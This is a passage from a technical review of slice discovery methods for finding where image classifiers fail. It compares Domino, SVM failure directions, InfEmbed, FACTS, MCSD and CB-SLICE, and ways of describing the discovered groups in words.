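| One for all the photographs | −1.39 | −13.86 |
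| One per class | −1.30 | −6.80 |
| One per combination of label and prediction | −1.30 | −1.30 |

At $\gamma=10$, the objective strongly favours four components, two of which contain only errors. The method therefore splits a failure that affects both classes across several components, none of which has the classifier's actual accuracy of 70% on dark photographs.

The assumption that failures form compact clusters in embedding space is doubtful. Yu and colleagues divided CelebA by hair colour and gender and measured the variance of the embeddings in each group. A narrow group, such as blond men, should vary less than a broader group that contains it, but it did not always do so. *PRIME* (2023) also reports that distance in embedding space can be a misleading measure of similarity in meaning.

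Plumb and colleagues examined two-dimensional embeddings of several large image datasets. Several known failures were separate from the other images, but many formed a small cluster or an unusual shape that a standard clustering algorithm would probably not return. In their tests on synthetic images, Domino and three other methods were all less likely to find failures that depended on whether a square was above the middle of the picture, perhaps because an embedding represents which objects are present better than where they are.

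The SVM method assumes that a linear rule in CLIP space can separate most errors from most correct answers. Such a rule can represent some combinations of attributes. If "woman" and "hat" are coordinates with values of 0 or 1, the decision value $1.5-\text{woman}-\text{hat}$ is negative only for women in hats. But a linear rule on these two coordinates cannot represent a failure that occurs when exactly one of the attributes is present.

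A low held-out score could mean that the errors are scattered or that they follow a nonlinear pattern. Training a more flexible classifier on the same errors could help distinguish the two, if there are enough errors to avoid overfitting.

*CB-SLICE* more directly compares a Gaussian mixture with a linear layer that assigns examples to several groups. On pairs of handwritten digits, membership in the mixture's groups predicted the true concepts and the model's concept predictions more accurately, by up to about ten percentage points, but the mixture also had about twice as many parameters. Both methods used concept scores instead of CLIP embeddings, and neither trained a separate SVM for each class, so the result is only indirect evidence against the method of Jain and colleagues.

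### Hard, spurious and mislabelled groups

Even a method that recovers a group perfectly does not explain why the classifier fails on it. The images may contain less usable information about the label, for example because they are badly blurred. The classifier may rely on a spurious cue even though the images contain enough information. Or the labels may be wrong.

The noisy ImageNet experiment by Jain and colleagues is an example of a shared failure without a spurious cue. They describe the noisy images as simply "hard". The network was 43.0% accurate on these images and, inferring from its overall accuracy, about 54.8% accurate on the clean ones.

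The SVMs detected this difference, although the pattern was weak. Even a rule that flagged exactly the noisy images would have a balanced accuracy of only about 0.56 if every class had these average accuracies. Noisy images would also appear at the top of the list if the network had learned to associate noise with particular classes.

The noisy images may have been an underrepresented group, although Jain and colleagues say they were not. Noise affected 10% of the training images but 50% of the test images, so the network may have had too few noisy examples to learn from. Jain and colleagues expected that giving these images more weight or adding more of them would not help, but they did not test this. If extra noisy training images closed the gap, a shortage of examples would be at least part of the explanation.

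Comparing accuracy across classes can help identify a spurious correlation, as it did for the front-to-back X-rays, but it is not conclusive. A classifier might assign most unclear images to one class, which would raise accuracy on that class and lower it on the others even without a spurious correlation in the training data.

Wrong labels can produce the same evidence as real classifier mistakes. A collapsed lung that the classifier misses and a healthy lung wrongly labelled as collapsed could have similar embeddings, the same recorded label and the same prediction. Neither method can distinguish the two cases using only this information. A radiologist would have to reread the X-rays, ideally without seeing the original labels.

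Labelling mistakes can also hide a failure completely. Suppose a faulty rule labels every collapsed lung from one scanner as healthy, in both the training and validation data. The classifier could learn to repeat this mistake and appear perfectly accurate on X-rays from that scanner, leaving no recorded errors for either method to find.

### What evidence of cause requires

The best evidence that a feature causes errors comes from changing only that feature. This is easy with noise, because an investigator can test the same photograph with and without it. Comparing patients with and without chest drains gives weaker evidence, because the two groups may also differ in other ways.

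To test whether a classifier relies on chest drains to detect collapsed lungs, investigators could digitally erase the drains from X-rays of treated patients. On separate copies, they would also need to erase a similar area elsewhere, in case the editing itself affects the classifier. Suppose the classifier detects 95 of 100 collapsed lungs in the original images, 60 with the drains erased and 93 with other areas erased. This would show that it relies heavily on drains, though the 60 remaining detections would suggest that it also uses other evidence.

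*CB-SLICE* uses concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as a bird's size, and then predict the class from those concepts. An investigator can replace one predicted concept without editing the image, keep the others fixed and measure how the class prediction changes.

In one example, the classifier mistook a group of land birds for water birds. The watery background doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the classifier got about 80% of land birds on water right. The analysis also pointed to an incorrect prediction that the birds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were water birds, so this error made the wrong class much more likely. This kind of evidence shows how the class prediction depends on the concepts, but not which pixels led to the wrong size. It also requires a list of concepts that includes the relevant one.

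A combination of attributes with a high error rate is weaker evidence. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applied SliceLine to a language model's results on LongBench v2, a test with long documents. One group, defined by the text's length, its overlap with the question and its density of named entities, had an error rate of 93%. The paper cautions that such a combination is the result of a search and does not show that each property helps to explain the errors.

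### Who decides that a group matters

A purely statistical criterion has the advantage that anyone can apply it to the same data and get the same answer. It can also detect problems that nobody can describe, such as a faint texture in X-rays from one type of scanner. A hospital could send those X-rays to a radiologist without knowing what the texture was.

People can see patterns that do not correspond to real failures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to describe where an object detector failed, based on groups of images. For groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, the number of images that matched a description was not significantly associated with whether the detector really underperformed on such images. Different people often described the same group differently. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest association,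 but it shows that images that look coherent as a group are not enough to establish a real failure.

The best argument for a human criterion is that error rates alone cannot identify a useful group. Any collection of mistakes has an error rate of 100%, and whether a cluster is compact depends on the choice of embedding. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that fails to recognise stop signs in snow. Its developers need that description before they can collect more snowy images or delay the car's release in snowy regions.

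Human judgement can also guide the search itself. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025), an algorithm selects errors and an annotator decides whether they share a pattern. In experiments on toxic comment detection, the best strategies needed only 2–10% of the available group labels to identify several human-defined groups with competitive accuracy. This reduces the labelling work, but the result still depends on which patterns the annotator recognises.

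An audit needs both criteria because they test different things. A person can judge whether a description makes sense and is useful, and measurements on new images can show whether the model does worse on the group described.

Neither criterion determines how large a gap has to be. Even the comparison group varies between papers. Eyuboglu and colleagues compare a group with all other examples, Yu and colleagues with the whole dataset and Johnson and colleagues with all images of the same class. If a group makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, then

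$$\text{gap to the whole dataset}=(1-p)\times\text{gap to the rest}.$$

In the noisy ImageNet experiment, $p$ is 0.5. Accuracy on noisy images was 11.8 percentage points lower than on clean images, but only 5.9 points lower than on the whole test set. With a ten-point margin, the noisy images would count as an error slice in the first comparison but not in the second.

Statistical significance does not settle whether a group is a failure mode either, because it depends on the group's size. If overall accuracy is 70%, a one-point drop in a group of 10,000 images is more than two standard errors, while a 20-point drop in a group of 20 is slightly less than two. A large relative difference can also fall within a fixed margin. If the error rate is 5% inside a group and 1% outside it, the gap is only four points, but errors are five times as likely inside the group. That might be acceptable for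 sorting holiday photographs but not for detecting collapsed lungs, so people who understand the consequences of an error need to choose the margin.

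## Variants that seek groups with a shared cause

A group can meet any accuracy margin and still contain errors with different causes. Domino groups errors that have similar embeddings and the same label and prediction, but these don't show why the classifier was wrong. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hip-fracture detector that is moved to a new hospital. It may fail on some X-rays because it relied on a signal from the first hospital's scanner, and on others because the patients differ from those in its training data. X-rays of both kinds could look alike and get the same wrong answer. Removing the scanner's signal from the training data would help with the first problem but not the second.

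Wang and colleagues therefore require the errors in a group to be "wrong for the same reason". Nobody can observe the reason for an error directly, so every method must use a substitute. Their method, InfEmbed, uses the training examples that influenced each prediction. FACTS uses the mistakes of a deliberately biased network, MCSD uses links between neighbouring images, and CB-SLICE uses a model's predictions of named concepts.

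### InfEmbed: errors with similar training influences

An influence function estimates how removing one training example and retraining the model would change the loss on a test example. Retraining once for every training example would take far too long, so the method uses calculus instead. At the end of training, the gradients of the training examples' losses sum to zero. Removing example $z'$ makes the sum nonzero, so retraining would shift the parameters slightly.

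Let $g(z)$ be the gradient of the loss on example $z$, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the training loss curves around the trained parameters. With $n$ training examples, removing $z'$ shifts the parameters by about $H^{-1}g(z')/n$. The loss on a test example $z$ then changes by about $1/n$ times

$$I(z',z)=g(z')^{\top}H^{-1}g(z).$$

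A positive value means that the loss would rise without $z'$, so $z'$ helps the model on $z$. A negative value means that $z'$ hurts it.

Each test example has one such value for every training example, and InfEmbed looks for test examples with similar lists of values. Because these lists are as long as the training set, it replaces them with influence embeddings $\mu(z)$ of 100 numbers, built so that $\mu(z')\cdot\mu(z)$ approximates $I(z',z)$. For two test examples $z_i$ and $z_j$, the squared distance between their lists of approximate influences is

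$$\sum_{m}\big[\mu(z'_m)\cdot(\mu(z_i)-\mu(z_j))\big]^2\;\le\;\Big(\sum_m\lVert\mu(z'_m)\rVert^2\Big)\,\lVert\mu(z_i)-\mu(z_j)\rVert^2 .$$

Examples with similar embeddings therefore also have similar lists, and InfEmbed can simply run k-means on the embeddings.

The calculation is easiest to follow for the classifier's last layer. Ignoring the Hessian, the similarity of two examples is

$$\big[(y-p)\cdot(y'-p')\big]\,\big[x\cdot x'\big],$$

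where $x$ is the input to the last layer, $y$ has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities. For an old face that the classifier calls young with 90% confidence, $y-p$ is (0.9, −0.9). The first bracket is 1.44 if the other example is an old face called young with 80% confidence, and −1.44 if it is a young face called old with 80% confidence. It is only 0.18 for an old face that the classifier gets right with 90% confidence. InfEmbed thus separates different types of error without needing Domino's exponent $\gamma$.

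In this simplified case, though, it uses much the same information as Domino, with the classifier's activations in place of CLIP. Any further information about causes must come from the Hessian and the earlier layers.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on trained models from the benchmark that accompanies Domino. The table shows precision-at-10, with Domino's score first.

| Data | Rare slices | Spurious correlations | Wrong labels |
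|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.40 / 0.65 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.60 / 0.67 |
| Medical images | 0.39 / 0.57 | 0.60 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| EEG recordings | 0.60 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.81 |

InfEmbed scored higher in eight of the nine comparisons. On SpotCheck, a benchmark of synthetic images, it found 91% of the planted failures, compared with 85% for PlaneSpot, but its false discovery rate was about twice as high (15% versus 7%).

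These scores measure how well a method recovers known groups, not whether the errors in a group share a cause. An experiment on X-rays of children's hands tests for a shared cause more directly. Wang and colleagues added a tag, a stripe or blur to every training image in one of five age categories and left the test images unchanged. In each case, the worst group that InfEmbed found consisted mostly of test images from that category. The researchers then looked up the group's "opponents", the training images with the most harmful influence on it, and found that about 80% came from the same category. Training images should normally help the network classify test images of the same class, but these had trained it to rely on a mark that the test images lacked.

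The method can also group images that look nothing alike. On ImageNet, one group combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, and its strongest opponents all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake. CLIP would probably have placed the two classes far apart. The evidence is weaker than in the X-ray experiment because Wang and colleagues searched for opponents among the test images instead of the training set.

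A test on news articles was less informative. A language model made 475 errors in sorting articles into four topics, and nine of InfEmbed's groups contained 92% of them. One combination of label and prediction dominated most of these groups, such as business articles that the model classified as world news, so sorting the errors by label and prediction would have produced similar groups. But one group of technology articles, about companies such as Google and Intel, appeared to have wrong labels.

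All of this depends on the accuracy of the influence estimates, which researchers dispute. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that the formula requires conditions that neural networks usually violate. Training often stops before the parameters settle, and the Hessian may have no inverse. The standard corrections make the formula usable but change what it estimates. *IMU* (2025) cites an earlier empirical study that found the estimates brittle, and notes that later work has defended them. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds them particularly unreliable when the training data are noisy. This matters for slice discovery because wrong labels are one of the main causes of error slices.

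Other evidence favours influence functions. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment on a network trained on two arithmetic tasks, in which influence reflected the internal circuits that different examples relied on. This weaker property may be enough for InfEmbed, whose clusters can be useful even if individual influence estimates are inaccurate, as long as errors with a common cause have similar patterns of influence. An engineer can check a group by removing its opponents from the training data, retraining the model and measuring whether accuracy on the group improves.

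InfEmbed requires the model's parameters and at least a sample of its training data. Estimating the Hessian takes most of the computing time, so Wang and colleagues used only some of the model's layers in several experiments. For ImageNet, these layers had 8.9 million parameters. The user still has to work out which feature of the opponents caused the errors.

### FACTS: amplifying the correlation first

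A network that has learned a spurious correlation may also have learned the proper features, or memorised the exceptions. Its predictions are then of little use for separating the images that fit the correlation from those that don't. Yenamandra and colleagues measured this on the version of NICO++ in which 95% of the images from each setting belonged to one class. An ordinary network's training accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points between typical and unusual settings.

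FACTS trains a second network under strong weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that forces the network to learn a simple rule. If grass is easier to recognise than a bird, the network learns to predict "bird" whenever an image contains grass and has little capacity left for exceptions. In the same test, the gap in training accuracy grew to 23 points. The network now scores a bird on grass and a bird on water very differently, so a clustering algorithm can easily separate them.

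The right penalty is not obvious in advance, so Yenamandra and colleagues train networks with five different values. They keep the one for which the predicted probability of the correct label varies most within each class. For example, if 95% of a class fits the correlation, a network that gives these images a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.1 has a variance of

$$0.95\times0.05\times(0.9-0.1)^2\approx0.030 .$$

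A network that gives them 0.95 and 0.85 has a variance of only about 0.0005. FACTS would choose the first network even though it is the worse classifier.

The next step fits a mixture model within each class by maximising

$$\sum_i\log\sum_j \pi_j\,\mathcal N(z_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)\,\mathcal N(b_i;\nu_j,\Lambda_j)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the CLIP embedding and $b_i$ contains the biased network's logits, its scores for all the classes before it converts them to probabilities. Each component has its own mean and covariance for both, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the logits. FACTS uses these logits where Domino uses the original classifier's definite prediction.

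The biased network also helps separate the unusual settings from one another. In the NICO++ test, mammals typically appeared on rocks and boats on water. The biased network therefore tends to mistake a bird on rocks for a mammal and a bird on water for a boat, so its mistake identifies the setting. This explains why precision-at-10 was 0.62 with both CLIP and the biased network's logits, 0.58 with those logits alone and 0.38 with CLIP alone. When Yenamandra and colleagues kept CLIP but replaced the biased network's logits with an ordinary network's, the score fell to 0.36.

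The benchmark suited this approach because each unusual setting was associated with a different wrong class. With two classes, there is only one wrong answer, so the logits are much less useful for identifying which unusual setting an image comes from. FACTS and Domino scored the same on the two-class bird and hair-colour datasets.

FACTS searches for images that contradict the correlation, so it can also find unusual groups on which the original classifier does well. This could help uncover memorised exceptions before they cause errors on new data, but an engineer must check the original classifier's accuracy on each group.

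FACTS only looks for spurious correlations, and it assumes that no image contains more than one spurious attribute. Yenamandra and colleagues tested it on only one network architecture. They also tried training a single network with a gradually reduced penalty instead of training five networks. This version found unusual images slightly better on the two-class datasets and worse on NICO++. *LADDER*, which proposes a competing method, reports that the groups from FACTS and Domino often mix unrelated attributes.

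### MCSD: closeness along the data's surface

Gaussian components and k-means clusters both group examples near a centre, but images of a single failure may form a long, curved band. For example, the embeddings of faces might change gradually as the faces turn from the front to the side, so that the two ends of the band are far apart even though every face has close neighbours. A component centred on the middle of the band could miss both ends and include unrelated images inside the curve.

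Yu and colleagues measure coherence by these neighbours. They set $q_{ij}=1$ if image $j$ is among the ten nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group $S$ is

$$\mathrm{MC}(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j\in S}q_{ij},$$

the average number of each member's ten neighbours that also belong to the group. Their method, MCSD, gives each validation example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

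$$\sum_i w_iL_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n,$$

where $L_i$ is the classifier's loss on example $i$ and $\alpha$ is the largest share of the $n$ examples that the group may contain. The examples with the highest weights form the group.

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much neighbours count relative to errors. A group of 100 scattered images with an average loss of 3 scores 300. A group of 100 images with an average loss of 1 and six internal neighbours each scores $100+600\lambda$, which is higher once $\lambda$ exceeds one third. At $\lambda=1$, a group with the same number of neighbours and no loss would score 600, also beating the scattered errors. In their case studies, Yu and colleagues therefore consider only values of $\lambda$ that produce a group with performance clearly below average (by at least 15 points of accuracy for image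 classifiers), then choose the value that gives the highest compactness. For blond people in CelebA, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 2 increased compactness from 2.9 to 8.1, while accuracy in the group rose only from 27.8% to 33.8%.

The sampled images from MCSD's group all showed men, whereas Domino's group, which had similar accuracy, also included many women. On 886 models from Domino's benchmark, MCSD had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino for all three causes of failure.

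| Cause | Spotlight | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | 0.323 | 0.362 | 0.474 |
| Rare slice | 0.287 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Wrong labels | 0.432 | 0.517 | 0.606 |

These scores are better evidence for the method than its high compactness, which it maximises directly. They are not comparable with InfEmbed's results, even though both studies drew on the same benchmark. Domino scored 0.525 on rare slices in this study but 0.40 on rare slices in natural images in the study by Wang and colleagues. That difference is larger than MCSD's advantage over Domino.

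MCSD needs only a loss for each example, so it also works for tasks other than classification. Yu and colleagues applied it to a pedestrian detector for driving scenes. In the group MCSD found, the detector's average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The images sampled from this group all showed night scenes.

However, the method still groups images by appearance, and a chain of neighbours can link different failures. On chest X-rays, it selected frontal views among the ill patients and side views among the healthy ones. This would fit a classifier that treats a side view as a sign of illness, but neither group proves that this is the cause.

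The preset group size is another weakness. Yu and colleagues used 5% of the data for validation sets of fewer than 5,000 images and 1% for larger ones. Blond men happen to make up about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so the 5% limit suited that failure well. With a limit of 30%, accuracy in the group rose to 67.7%, not far below the 76.4% for all blond people. MCSD also finds only one group at a time, so users have to remove that group's members and run it again to find another. It took 39 seconds on 3,056 images, compared with 1.3 seconds for Domino, but this is still practical.

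### CB-SLICE: errors in named concepts

*CB-SLICE* looks for causes in how the model reaches its prediction. It works only on concept bottleneck models, which predict concepts and then convert them into a class, so a wrong class must come from wrong concepts or from the conversion.

The method first selects the concepts that most affect the class predictions on misclassified examples. If the model gives concept $i$ a probability of $\hat c_i$, its score on one example is

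$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{i=0}\,\Vert\,\hat y)+\hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{i=1}\,\Vert\,\hat y).$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original distribution over classes, $\hat y_{i=0}$ and $\hat y_{i=1}$ are the distributions after setting the concept to absent and present, respectively, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

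This score could cause the filter to discard a concept that the model consistently gets wrong with high confidence. In these experiments, the final step receives each concept as either present or absent, so setting a concept to the value it already has changes nothing. If switching it to the other value would produce a divergence of 2, the score is 0.8 for a concept with a probability of 0.6 but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.95. The filter still helped on the Waterbirds dataset, where clustering on the selected concepts worked better than clustering on all of them.

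CB-SLICE then fits a Gaussian mixture to the selected concepts' logits, using only misclassified examples. The objective has two additional terms that favor groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same predicted concepts. The images in a group should therefore be similar and involve the same mistakes about concepts.

The next table compares it with Domino on two kinds of bottleneck model. A sequential model learns the concepts first and then the classes, while a joint model learns both together. Purity is the share of the best-matching group's members that belong to the known slice.

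| Dataset | Training | Precision-at-10, Domino | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Purity, Domino | Purity, CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Sequential | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| Waterbirds | Joint | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | Sequential | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| CelebA | Joint | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Sequential | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
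| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Joint | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | Sequential | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | Joint | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE scored higher than Domino throughout, but GEORGE matched its precision (0.83) on the sequential MetaShift model. The comparison did not include InfEmbed, FACTS or MCSD.

Part of the advantage comes from discarding the correct predictions. The reported accuracies imply that the joint Waterbirds model made about 38 errors on land birds, 30 of them against water backgrounds, and 57 on water birds, 16 of them against land backgrounds. Putting all the errors from each class into one group would give an average purity of about 0.53, more than twice Domino's. Random samples of ten from these two groups would have a precision of 0.53 on average, not far below Domino's 0.62.

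Domino's settings may also have put it at a disadvantage. It used four components on Waterbirds, a number chosen by silhouette score, while CB-SLICE used ten. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 25 for Domino in their main experiments.

Both bottleneck models were more than 99% accurate on land birds against land backgrounds, but 81.9% and 80.6% accurate on land birds against water. The background therefore greatly affected accuracy, but it was not the only cause of failure, as the earlier example of misjudged size showed.

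CB-SLICE can also find groups in which the model recognises the concepts but still predicts the wrong class. In MNIST-Sum, a model has to add two digits, and 90% of the training images with two 1s were red. The bottleneck models got every pair of 1s wrong when it was not red. In the group that CB-SLICE found, the models had recognised both digits correctly, so the fault was in the step from concepts to sum. An engineer would need more examples of that combination rather than a better digit recogniser.

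This level of detail requires complete and accurate concept annotations. The Waterbirds experiment used 112 labelled features of birds and four labelled backgrounds, so the annotations already included the known shortcut. A model can generate the labels automatically, as CLIP did in the MetaShift experiment, but wrong or missing concepts may hide a failure or lead to a false explanation.

Replacing an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck model can also change the failures being studied. On water birds photographed on land, the ordinary network was 75.0% accurate, the joint bottleneck model 63.6%, and the sequential bottleneck model 47.7%.

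### When the extra cost is worthwhile

Domino is a sensible starting point because it needs only black-box access to the model, as Eyuboglu and colleagues note. If the groups it finds have an obvious theme and new images confirm the problem, a more demanding method may add little.

MCSD needs the least computation of the four alternatives. It is worth trying when Domino's groups look mixed, or when the model is an object detector or another system that Domino cannot handle. Users should try several group sizes, since they rarely know how common a failure is.

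FACTS makes sense when engineers suspect several spurious correlations in each class and have the resources to train extra networks. It is a poor choice if rare groups or wrong labels are the more likely problem.

InfEmbed is most useful to a team that has the training data and can change it, because the method identifies particular examples to inspect, relabel or remove. An outside auditor who can only submit inputs to a model cannot use InfEmbed.

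CB-SLICE is a good choice for a team that already uses a concept bottleneck model. For other teams, the annotations and the new model are hard to justify unless the concepts are easy to list and the team is willing to replace its current classifier with the bottleneck model.

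## Describing a discovered group in words

An engineer who receives a ranked list of images still has to work out what the images have in common. CLIP embeds both text and images, so a program can search for a phrase whose embedding matches the group.

### Domino's nearest phrase

Domino starts with a list of candidate phrases and computes an embedding $t$ for each. It then averages the embeddings of the images in a slice, weighted by how strongly each image belongs to it. This average alone would be a poor guide. In a slice of misclassified cars every picture shows a car, so the nearest phrase would probably be "a photo of a car". Domino therefore subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class and returns the phrase

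$$\arg\max_t\; t\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}}).$$

Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for cars and one for snow. The slice average is (0.8, 0.5), the class average is (0.8, 0.1), and the phrases "car" and "snow" lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). With the slice average alone, "car" scores 0.8 and "snow" scores 0.5. Subtracting the class average leaves (0, 0.4), so "car" scores 0 and "snow" scores 0.4.

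The class average includes the slice's own images, but this doesn't change the ranking of phrases if those images all belong to that class. If the slice makes up a share $p$ of the class, the difference between the slice average and the class average is $(1-p)$ times the gap between the slice and the rest of the class, so every phrase's score shrinks by the same factor.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built a separate phrase list for each kind of data. For CelebA they wrote thirty templates with gaps, such as "a photo of a … woman". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, filled the gaps to produce 100,000 phrases, and they kept the 10,000 it rated most plausible. For ImageNet they put "a photo of" in front of each of the 10,000 most common words on English Wikipedia. For X-rays and EEGs they used text from doctors' reports.

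On natural images, they counted how often the name of the known slice, or a synonym, appeared at the top of the list.

| Cause of the slice | Ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare subgroup | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Spurious correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Wrong labels | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These are strong results, since a random choice from 10,000 phrases would almost never be right. But the correct name was missing from the top ten in 43% to 51% of cases, and a user who didn't already know the answer could not tell which cases those were. The evidence for medical data is limited to examples. In three EEG tests, the top-ranked reports mentioned young patients, on whom the seizure classifier did badly. But a doctor's report covers many things, so the reader has to pick out the relevant one.

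Missing features are harder to name. For collapsed lungs without a chest drain, the difference vector should point away from drains, so "chest drain" gets a very low score, but "no chest drain" does not necessarily get a high one. It therefore helps to read the lowest-scoring phrases too.

### Scoring captions along the failure direction

Jain and colleagues do not average a group of images. They score each caption directly against the SVM's failure direction $w$. Each class has a generic reference caption with embedding $r$, such as "a photo of a person". A candidate caption with embedding $c$ adds some detail, such as a moustache. The score depends only on what the detail adds:

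$$h(\hat c)=w\cdot\hat c+b,\qquad \hat c=\frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert_2}.$$

As with images, the most negative score marks the hardest cases, although a formula in the paper's appendix contradicts this convention by selecting the highest score for errors. Reading both the highest- and lowest-scoring captions helps when the hard cases lack a feature. For collapsed lungs, "with a chest drain" could appear as the easiest caption even if no caption described the drain's absence.

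Dividing by the length of the embedding difference stops a caption from ranking first just because it changes the embedding a lot. Suppose $w=(1,0)$, and "a photo of a woman" differs from the reference by (−0.2, 0), while "a photo of a woman in a crowded street" differs by (−0.3, 0.4). The raw products with $w$ are −0.2 and −0.3, so the longer caption would rank first for the negative direction. After normalisation they are −1 and −0.6, and the simpler caption ranks first because its difference points exactly in that direction.

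Jain and colleagues tested the captions on the CIFAR-100 networks trained on few examples of one subcategory in each broad category. The correct caption had the most negative score in 80% of the twenty categories and one of the two most negative scores in 95%. This test was much easier than Domino's because the only candidates were the names of the five subcategories, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time, or 40% with two attempts.

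The two methods also described failures of the same CelebA age classifier. The table leaves out the opening words "a photo of".

| Method | Group | Top three descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Failure direction | Errors on old faces | A young woman with an oval face, with heavy makeup, with brown hair |
| Failure direction | Errors on young faces | A man with no beard, with his mouth slightly open, with a smile |
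| Domino | First slice | Her debut album, Carole Lombard, Tina Turner |
| Domino | Second slice | A compelling man, a satisfied man, a hungry man |

Both sets of phrases point to gender, but in Domino's first slice a reader has to infer it from two celebrities' names. Jain and colleagues attribute such narrow phrases to the way Domino selects them, which is by closeness to the slice's average. The lists of candidate phrases probably matter at least as much. Domino's list came from a language model and included celebrities, while the other list had 297 captions built from three adjectives, three nouns and the attributes that CelebA's annotators recorded. A fair comparison of the scoring rules would use the same list for both methods.

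The captions from the failure direction need interpretation too. No one in the "old" class is labeled young, yet all three captions for its errors contain "young woman". They may reflect old women who look young, whom the classifier would be more likely to classify as young. The captions also don't show that oval faces or brown hair cause mistakes, since these details may just be associated with women.

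### What a list of candidates leaves out

The method can choose only from the captions it receives. For CIFAR-10 cats, Jain and colleagues combined eight colours, or none, with a short list of places and backgrounds to make 99 captions. They found that white cats on grass were hard for the network and brown cats indoors were easy. If the network had failed on cats seen from behind, none of the captions could have described that failure, and the method would still have returned the colour and place that fit best.

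The list of captions also depends on human knowledge. The ImageNet network's sensitivity to people holding a tench was easy to express because the researchers had included "with a person" among the captions for fish. They had grouped the 1,000 classes under 37 broader headings and written suitable phrases for most of the headings. They also replaced unusual class names with these headings because CLIP may not represent a word like "tench" well.

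A longer list covers more possibilities but makes an irrelevant phrase more likely to be chosen. Jain and colleagues warn that a nonsensical caption may have no meaningful embedding, and that the SVM, trained only on images of one class, may give arbitrary scores to captions about anything else. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) cites "a photo of skiing at sandal" as an example of the descriptions such methods can return.

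### Turning the direction into an image

A diffusion model can generate a picture of the failure, which avoids the need for a caption list. The model starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, usually guided by text. Some diffusion models take their guidance from a CLIP embedding, so the failure direction can replace part of the text.

Jain and colleagues start from the reference caption's embedding $r$ and rotate it towards $-w$, with both vectors scaled to length 1:

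$$z=\frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,r+\frac{\sin(\alpha\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,(-w),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. At $\alpha=0$ the model receives the plain caption, and larger values should give harder images. They usually set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the two vectors are perpendicular, this is a turn of nine degrees, and $z$ is about $0.99\,r-0.16\,w$. The image should therefore still show a cat, but one with more of the features associated with errors. Rotating towards $+w$ gives easy images.

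For CIFAR-10 cats, the hard images showed white cats on grass, matching the caption. The original classifier was least accurate on the hard images and most accurate on the easy ones, with 100 images per class. Jain and colleagues also used the captions to generate extra training images.

Someone still has to look at the pictures and describe what has changed. The generator may also add details unrelated to the failure, such as a garden fence whenever it draws grass, and the viewer could mistake these for part of it. The SVM and the generator must use the same version of CLIP. This rules out popular models such as the original Stable Diffusion, because it uses output from an earlier stage of CLIP's text encoder.

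### Taking the words from the errors

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, describe Bias-to-Text, which needs neither clusters nor a prepared vocabulary. A captioning model describes every misclassified image in a class, and a standard algorithm extracts the common keywords. CLIP then scores each keyword $a$ by

$$s(a)=\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{wrong}})-\text{sim}(a,D_{\text{correct}}),$$

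where sim is the average cosine similarity between the keyword and a set of images. The second term removes words that fit the whole class. In a test on water birds, "bird" and "species" scored close to zero, while "bamboo" scored 2.85.

The method found "man" for errors on blond people and "forest" for errors on water birds. It also suggested failures that nobody had planted. An ImageNet classifier misclassified ants as bees in pictures whose captions mentioned flowers. On Dollar Street, a collection of household objects from countries with different incomes, the keyword for misclassified wardrobes was "cave". Many of the wardrobes from poorer countries stood in dark places that looked like caves. A keyword can therefore be literally wrong and still identify the right images, if someone looks at them.

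Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and what they call subgroup accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both measures compare the keyword's CLIP similarity to correctly classified images with its similarity to misclassified ones, so they would be closely related for almost any classifier. Subgroup accuracy is the AUC of these similarities. For "bamboo" it is 0.29, which means that a random correctly classified bird image has a 29% chance of being closer to the word than a random misclassified one.

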